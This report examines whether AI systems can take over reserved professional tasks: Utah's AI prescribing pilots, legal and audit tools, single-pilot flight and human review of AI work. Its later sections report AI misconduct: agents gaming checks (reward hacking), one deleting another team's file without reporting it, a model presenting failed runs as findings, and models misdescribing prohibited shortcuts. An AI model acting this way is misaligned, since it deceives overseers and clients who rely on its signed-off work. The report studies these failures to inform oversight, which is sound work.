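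The largest change is the agreement with Nolla Health, whose system is allowed to diagnose acne in adults and issue the first prescription for it. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne.

| | Doctronic's original contract | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
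| System prescribes, doctor reviews soon afterwards | 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| System prescribes, doctor reviews a sample | Monthly | Weekly |

A first prescription is a bigger legal step than a renewal. When Doctronic's system renews a drug, a human has at some point decided that the patient should take it, whereas Nolla's system has no earlier decision to rely on. But the worst likely mistake with an acne cream is much less serious than the worst mistake with a blood thinner, so a regulator that weighted errors by harm might well worry more about the renewals. The main danger in Nolla's trial is probably that the system will mistake another skin problem for acne.

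Nolla's limits are also easier to enforce, because its system is more like a defibrillator than a general-purpose chatbot. The company says the system can only choose from treatments approved in advance and cannot write its own prescriptions.

The published evidence for Nolla's accuracy is no better than it was for Doctronic's. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but ASCO AI in Oncology's report does not give the number of cases or identify the clinicians. Even if there are no serious errors among the first 100 patients in Utah, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 3%. If doctors then review all 500 patients in the second stage and again find none, the upper limit falls to 0.5%, though those patients will already have their prescriptions by then.

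### Outside evaluators and stricter terms

Utah appears to have learned from the first agreement. According to the Office, a system must now ordinarily reach a set rate of agreement with doctors before moving to lighter review. The Office will also send new proposals to outside evaluators for clinical and technical vetting. Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, provides for state-approved auditors to receive data for statistical checks. In Doctronic's trial, the Office began an independent review only after launch, and the agreement rates published in May came from the company's doctors.

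A numerical target is useful only if the rest of the test is sound. A system could reach 95% agreement by handling only easy cases, or by sending each disagreement to another doctor until one approves. The outside evaluators would help most by choosing the cases and reviewers themselves, checking some decisions against full medical records, and publishing the number of cases alongside the percentages.

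The state has kept expanding the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the state as "doubling down" despite the controversy, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the Office has said it would have to decide on any continuation. In July the company's doctors were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

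Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned in a commentary described by TechTarget that such a trial could lead to "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny. The state reviewed Nolla's agreement separately, so it is not an example. Doctronic's plans are closer to one, because Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe, and the state could learn little about those drugs from evidence about tablets. Mello also thought the contract was unclear about who would be responsible for injuries, and in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) she said the courts had not yet settled the matter.

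### What Utah cannot waive

A state can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's trial raises questions under federal law about whether the system is a medical device, whether it therefore needed the FDA's permission before the trial began, and whether anyone but a licensed human may issue the first prescription. In response to such concerns, the Office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, and Doctronic's contract makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

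The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic trial, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the trial continue, but it is not an authorisation like the one the FDA gave the eye-screening system IDx-DR, whose manufacturer had to show how the system performed. The FDA could also change its mind. If a court then held that federal law requires a human prescriber, Utah would have to argue that the doctor named on each prescription counts as the prescriber, even where that doctor has never considered the patient's case.

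## Evidence from law, auditing and flight

Evidence about AI in law, auditing and flight is thinner than in medical imaging, and much of it measures something other than whether a decision was right. One reason is that the results of decisions in these professions are harder to study. A doctor who renews the wrong drug may find out from the patient's next blood test, but lawyers rarely find out that they overlooked a good argument, and auditors may learn years later, or never, that they missed a fraud. Airline crashes are obvious, but they are too rare for a study to count.

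### AI products compared with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared legal products with lawyers twice in 2025. For its *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February, law firms supplied typical tasks and model answers. The best product scored about 95% on questions about a supplied document, and the lawyers about 70%. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking proposed changes on a contract), with about 80% against 65%. A second round in October used 200 legal research questions. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%.

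These scores probably overstate the products' ability a little, because vendors could choose which tasks to enter and could withdraw. The tests also gave every participant a definite question, whereas clients often don't know what to ask a solicitor or which of their papers matter. So the comparisons are good evidence that AI can do well-defined legal tasks as well as lawyers, but weak evidence about whether it can run a case.

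*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students generally worked faster and better with either of two AI tools. They included more invented material when they used a general reasoning model, but not noticeably more when they used a tool that looked up legal sources before answering. The trial tested AI only as an assistant, and both tools are now old.

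### Invented citations

The best-known failures of AI in law are citations of cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which ChatGPT had made up. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

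Penalties have since become harsher. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred him to his regulator. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring anyone. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of such cases, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by the end of 2025, many involving people without a lawyer.

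This record shows that a duty to sign personally doesn't guarantee that the signer has checked anything. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. It also reflects how lawyers used AI, mostly through general chatbots. A firm that checked every citation against a legal database before filing would catch nearly all of these errors.

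### Missed arguments

An invented case is easy to detect, unlike a missed argument, which leaves nothing to look up. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, and the other side has a strong reason to do so.

Suppose a company sues a man in England over an unpaid invoice that fell due seven years ago. The limit for an ordinary contract claim is six years, so he has a complete defence, but he must raise it himself. An AI system drafts his defence and argues only that the goods were faulty. Every sentence in the draft is true and every case it cites exists. The company's lawyer has no reason to point out the omission, and the man pays, believing that he had a weak case, so the error will never appear in a database of AI errors.

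An AI agent made such an omission in a tax task. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells AI training data, gives agents 50 realistic tax jobs involving 1,789 files. In one, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but not that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. She hadn't asked, but a good adviser would have mentioned the deadline because property sales often run late.

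Somebody checking that answer line by line would find no mistake. To notice what is missing, the checker has to know what a complete answer contains, which takes about as much expertise as writing one. A test can avoid this problem by using cases where several experts have already agreed on the points a competent lawyer would raise, and counting how many the system finds. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were also omissions, so a regulator of legal AI should expect the same. Automatic citation checks will probably make invented cases much rarer, and the number of visible errors will then fall even if the systems miss as many arguments as before.

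### Garfield, an authorised AI law firm

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, and charges as little as £2 for a first reminder letter. Many of its customers would otherwise have written off the debt, so the realistic comparison is often with having no lawyer.

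The SRA said it had sought reassurance about how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect clients' information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also described several limits:

- The system may not propose case law, where the SRA considered the risk of invented material high.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces.

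The ban on case law removes the kind of error that is easiest to detect. It is a minor restriction in this market, because an undisputed invoice seldom depends on precedent. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a plumber who is owed £800 can confirm the amount and the date but can't tell whether the claim names the right legal entity, which is why he went to a law firm. His approval therefore doesn't make the use of AI assistive unless a solicitor also reads each document before it goes out.

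Garfield is a precedent for fitting AI into an existing licence. The SRA authorised a firm, with people it can discipline, and did not license the software. But the conditions it announced concern how the firm works and include no maximum error rate, so the authorisation is not evidence that the system performs as well as a solicitor. Good evidence of its performance would be fairly easy to collect, since debt claims are numerous and similar. The SRA could ask solicitors to independently prepare a random sample of the claims the system handles, then compare what the solicitors and the system missed.

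### What an auditor's signature attests

A company's auditor signs a report for its shareholders. In the United Kingdom, the person who led the audit signs in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the report, the auditor gives an opinion that the accounts show a true and fair view, with "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor also states that the audit was carried out to professional standards.

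An auditor who checked nothing at an honest company would sign a correct opinion but a false account of the work. Investors could not tell that the checks had been skipped, because an auditor who routinely did this would nearly always be right, like a technician who approves every dose without looking at it.

That makes the effect of AI on audits hard to measure by outcomes. Suppose one audit in 100 misses a material misstatement that later comes to light, and a new tool would halve that rate. By the same formula as for a prescribing trial, detecting the improvement with 90% power would take about 6,200 audits with the tool and as many without it. Researchers would also have to wait years for the misstatements to surface.

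Firms have apparently not tried to measure it in other ways either. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published a review of how six firms approve automated tools, including some that use AI. The review found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", according to a news report reposted as caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025). Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) lists the firms as Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars.

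The FRC's review, *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), is less critical than the headlines about it. Most firms had well-established procedures for approving a tool before use. All of them tested whether it worked as intended and gave reliable outputs for the data it received, and they often ran pilots, sometimes on lower-risk audits first. Several were working on ways to monitor the tools' use and their effect on quality. The FRC stressed that it was describing practice, not setting requirements.

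Still, the firms' approval processes have gaps that matter to anyone who wants to let software sign. Only two of the six firms recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents, though others covered them in training. Some firms did not require central approval for tools used by only a few audit teams, and left the check to those teams. The FRC also uses "certification" to mean a firm's approval of a tool for its own use, without a finding by any outside body.

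The tests also did not check whether the data fed into a tool was complete and accurate. The firms told the FRC that this is each audit team's responsibility. Even with a perfect tool, auditors would therefore still have to find anything the client had kept out of the ledger.

The FRC's guidance, published alongside the review, requires auditors to document AI tools on the audit file. This helps an inspector see afterwards what a tool did, but it doesn't measure how well the tool did it. Firms could measure that much sooner than by waiting for scandals. An audit firm could plant false invoices in copies of old ledgers and count how many the tool and its staff each find, just as the hospitals that tested pharmacy technicians planted errors among the doses. It could also rerun audits of companies where a fraud later emerged. Neither test would show how the tool copes with a finance director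 who lies to it in person.

### Flying with one pilot

For airlines, by contrast, nobody disputes what counts as a crash, but two-pilot crews crash so rarely that an acceptable replacement could be only very slightly less safe.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways to fly with fewer pilots at the controls. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, the cockpit would have only one pilot. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), manufacturers argued that existing cockpit automation makes the first change possible and could lead to the second. EASA commissioned a study of whether either would be as safe as flying with two pilots. FLYER reports that a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the study.

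The study ended in June 2025. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that eMCO is as safe as a normal crew. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as a pilot collapsing, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking, in which each pilot catches the other's mistakes.

AFM's headline overstates the finding. EASA found that nobody could show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, not that it is less safe. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) describes the project as needing more research and new technology. The evidence was thinner for flights with no second pilot on board. EASA explains that its report on these flights built on the eMCO work, a literature review and an analysis of existing commercial flights with one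 pilot. If a regulator can't establish that a sleeping second pilot is an adequate backup, it has little basis for approving flights without one.

Some rough arithmetic shows why the proof is so difficult. Suppose that a pilot flying alone collapses or falls asleep once in 100,000 hours. To keep the resulting crashes within aviation's limit of one in a billion hours, the automation and the sleeping pilot would have to fail to recover in no more than one such event in 10,000:

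10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

By the rule of three, confirming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, each of which would involve waking someone from deep sleep to take over an aircraft. The reliability of cross-checking is even harder to measure, because cross-checking happens continuously and nobody records most of the mistakes it catches.

AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders single-pilot operations, it wants cockpits with systems for managing workload, monitoring the pilot's health and detecting security threats, among other things. Each of these systems would replace something the second pilot does without being asked. A regulator could usefully make a similar list for any reserved task, covering what the professional does besides the part the software has learned.

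### The first emergency automatic landing

In some small aircraft, automation can take over when the alternative is much worse. Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for aircraft that a single pilot may fly. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start the system, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. The FAA first approved it in 2020.

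On 20 December 2025, Autoland completed its first landing in a real emergency. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after taking off from Aspen, Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. Two pilots were on board and nobody was hurt. The operator said the pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. It said they chose to leave the system in control while they watched it because of the mountains, the icing and the risk of becoming incapacitated.

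One successful landing is very little evidence of reliability, since it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The pilots could also have taken over, so the landing did not quite test the system alone. The main evidence for Autoland is the testing behind its approval. Like a defibrillator, Autoland is meant for when nobody qualified can act. In that role, even a system that landed safely nine times in ten would save many lives, though no airline could use it on an ordinary flight.

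### General models on an employer's own tasks

Most companies that want AI to do professional work will build on general models, so it matters how well those models do ordinary office work without help. In October 2026, Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, ran its own test of six models on 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt and no human help.

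Epoch staff graded the results on the same points they would use to judge a colleague's work, and the best two models met 65% of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as nearly two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier points and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

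OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. This failure would worry anyone who relies on a signed report, because the write-up would look fine to a reader who didn't check the settings.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

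The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI ability, but they scored 17 points apart on Epoch's real work. A high rank on general benchmarks is therefore a poor reason to trust a model with a particular professional task. A low score on Epoch's work is also weak evidence that a model would fail at such a task. Epoch's tasks are open-ended and judged by its own standards, so a model that designs poor experiments might still renew prescriptions very well. Results like these also become outdated within months. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

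### Agents that cheat

An agent may also make its work look finished by satisfying whatever check decides success while neglecting the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often it happens across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
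| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Cheating matters more for reserved tasks than for most work because the professional who signs is often certifying that the checks were done, as when a mechanic signs off an inspection or an auditor signs an opinion. If an agent marks a check as done when it wasn't, the record is false even if the aircraft is sound, and a test that scores only the final answer won't detect this.

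Small rates also add up. If an audit consisted of 50 separate checks and the agent cheated independently on 0.8% of them, about a third of audits would contain at least one false check. At 4.1%, nearly nine in ten would. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the scenarios presumably offer more opportunity to cheat than routine work does. But 25 scenarios written by one company can't establish whether the rate in auditing would be higher or lower. A regulator would need scenarios from the task itself, such as a stock count where nobody at the warehouse answers the phone. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states a reasonable worry, but these results do not test it.

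Fable 5.2 did much better than Astra on Epoch's tasks but cheated about five times as often on Gray Swan's. Competence and honesty about the work therefore need separate tests, each with its own limit.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The lawyer in *Mata* made the same mistake when he asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five took prohibited shortcuts. When asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. They may have cheated more than reported, because the institute relied on an AI monitor that can miss instances.

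Using several agents can increase cheating if they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

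An audit firm that let one agent test sales, another test stock and a third review both could therefore end up with the same mistake repeated throughout the file. The firm would be safer if it kept the agents' work separate and stored a log, which none of them could edit, of the documents each one opened. The log can show whether an agent opened the bank confirmation, but not whether it compared the balance with the ledger, so somebody still has to repeat a random sample of the checks from the original documents.

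## What a professional's review of the machine's work adds

The usual compromise for a reserved task is to let an AI system do the work while a professional checks and signs it. This often satisfies the law, since an engineer can be in responsible charge of a design that she only reviewed and approved. But it may not be safer than letting the system decide alone, because a reviewer can overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and a good system makes far more correct ones.

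### When review reduces errors

Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Review reduces the number of errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 prescription renewals with an error rate of 1%, and a doctor who reviews them catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. She corrects 50 of the 100 errors but adds 198 new ones, so the error rate rises to about 2.5%. Her review would reduce errors only if she wrongly overturned less than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. If the system erred in 20% of cases, the same doctor would cut the errors from 2,000 to 1,160. If she catches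 half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, her review helps only when the system's error rate is above about 3.8%.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured similar quantities for experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. If they had correctly fixed every error they spotted and overturned every correct rating they doubted, their review would have reduced the number of errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

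A reviewer's usefulness depends on accepting correct work as well as catching errors. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), language models reviewed their own answers or those of other models. Models reviewing their own answers caught the most errors but didn't significantly improve accuracy, partly because they also rejected 35% of the correct answers.

*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Almost any careful reader would improve drafts with that many errors.

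The formula counts all errors equally. If the 50 errors the doctor caught were dangerous renewals and the 198 she added were needless refusals, her review would still reduce harm as long as a dangerous renewal was more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal. Some of her refusals might only delay a renewal until a blood test came back. Reviewers may also be better at catching large errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

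The formula also leaves out the benefit to later patients if the doctor reports a fault and the developer fixes it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, lowers d. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The effect on the three altered cases was probably larger, since the other three suggestions were sound. The trial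 included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

A machine's wrong suggestions can mislead experienced professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced ones' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Real products err much less often than that, so these figures don't predict results in a clinic. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

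A machine can also mislead a reviewer by leaving something out. Ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI. Where the AI missed the cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they also searched those images slightly less. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that human and machine errors are independent. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether false statements or omissions.

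Professionals can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing AI predictions to radiologists didn't improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. This is compatible with automation bias, since someone who can't tell good advice from bad will make both mistakes.

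Better explanations don't necessarily solve the problem. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that higher-quality rationales from a language model made readers of chest images less likely to reject correct suggestions (lower f) but more likely to accept wrong ones (lower d).

### Rare errors, little time and fading skill

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers when 1% of the mammograms showed one but found the same cancers when half did. If a system makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals, a doctor who reviews 40 a day will encounter one about every 25 working days. As the system improves, she gets even less practice at noticing its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed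 to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

However, rarity also makes people raise fewer false alarms, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in experiments with people labelling images. So f may fall along with d. A doctor who approves everything catches no errors and adds none, so the final error rate is the machine's. As systems improve, review may therefore stop catching errors without starting to add them.

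Time pressure can also weaken a professional's review. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) points out that a reviewer can find an error in a long, fluent analysis only if she already knows the right analysis or works it out herself. Checking properly can take about as long as doing the work, and an employer who bought the system to save time will want her to go faster. A larger volume of work can also outweigh better accuracy. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

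Reviewers may also lose the skill that review depends on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

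### Trials of professionals working with AI

Many trials find that professionals do better with AI than without it. That is a good reason to give them AI, but it doesn't show that professionals with AI do better than AI alone. Three trials of doctors diagnosing written cases measured the performance of doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone. Sánchez describes the first, by Goh and colleagues. The others are *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026).

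| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 doctors | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 doctors | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the second trial, the gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance.

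The kidney trial used GPT-5 and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them. Doctors changed just one of 69 answers from right to wrong. This is weak evidence that the doctors could resist bad advice, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that started out right, and the AI had probably suggested the right diagnosis in many of those cases too.

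Doctors have also done clearly better with AI than without it. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients' records with or without AMIE, a Google medical system. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had used AI found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and their accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with an AI assistant. They may also have adopted more of its wrong suggestions, but the difference could have been due to chance. One author works for the assistant's maker.

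*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a similar result in law. It tested an assistant for people reviewing debt claims in which the creditor asks to win because the defendant never replied. Reviewers using the assistant made 47% fewer errors in judging the date of the last payment and whether the debt was too old to enforce, and 62% fewer in judging the balance owed. Nobody argues for the defendant in these cases, so a reviewer who notices that the debt is too old to enforce may be the defendant's only protection.

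Results for image readers are more mixed. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with the same number written without them. The AI-assisted reports took 15.5% less time, and other radiologists rated samples from both groups as equally accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a study in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients with each of four commercial systems. Most became more confident and some became faster, but no system consistently made them more accurate.

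The Stockholm mammography trial remains the best example of a professional's review adding something useful to AI's work. One radiologist working with AI found 15 more cancers than AI alone, but also recalled 695 more women for tests.

### Signing without checking

All these studies assume that the professional actually checks the machine's work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer signed a brief without reading the cases it cited. The court could punish him, but his signature did not protect the client. Utah's named prescriber could also become a reviewer in name only, with the state's permission.

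By contrast, the drug manufacturer's quality team reviewed each risk rating for packaging incidents. Telling the team to be more careful might not have helped, because they needed to compare many incidents to see the pattern.

Review in name only is fairly easy to detect if someone keeps records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases. A reviewer who caught half of its errors would have less than a 1% chance of overriding none of 1,000 cases. An auditor could also look at how long each approval took. Neither measure proves that a review was good, since a reviewer could pass both checks by waiting and then overturning decisions at random.

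### Whether AI alone will outperform doctors who use it

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the health policy expert Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at tasks such as diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

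The main evidence on review in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining humans and AI improved results where humans were better than AI, but made results worse than AI alone where AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

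Emanuel said in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will increasingly introduce errors. At that error rate, a doctor who catches half of the AI's errors can wrongly overturn only about one correct decision in 2,000 before her review does more harm than good. Emanuel's argument assumes that doctors will keep intervening as errors become rarer, but they may stop.

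Some of the authors would profit if they are right. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, a primary care company run by his son and co-author, Neal Khosla. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare. It criticises *JAMA* for a press release that called the article a peer-reviewed study when it was an opinion piece. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't refute it. The medical associations on the other side also represent people whose jobs are at stake.

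Robert Wachter, who chairs the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco, expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class" (*A Giant Leap*). The American College of Physicians says AI should be limited to a supportive role and not replace doctors' decisions. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

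Whyte also replied that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but that medicine is not a collection of tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the profession but a weak argument for reserving any particular task to professionals, which is the issue when a regulator decides whether software may renew blood-pressure tablets.

The better objections concern the evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol noted that the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, and the authors concede that few were. This matters because, as an essay on the physician Vinay Prasad's website points out, a human expert had already gathered and checked the facts in the test cases and left out irrelevant details. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved doctors' records but not the rate of treatment failure. But that trial tested doctors with AI, so it counts against Wachter's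 prediction at least as much as against Emanuel's.

The article makes a strong case against assuming that a human check always helps. It doesn't show that AI alone is already better in ordinary practice. Even if it were, doctors might still usefully review some cases.

### Reviews that work better

A professional can decide before seeing the machine's answer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms. This is less clearly useful for diagnosis. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and those who answered first, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

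A doctor who knows help is coming may also give a careless first answer. In the kidney trial, doctors assigned to use AI got 25.4% of cases right before they saw its suggestion, while doctors who expected no help got 37.2%. The doctors were assigned to groups at random, so reduced effort is a plausible explanation. When doctors decide first, the employer also loses most of the time the system was meant to save.

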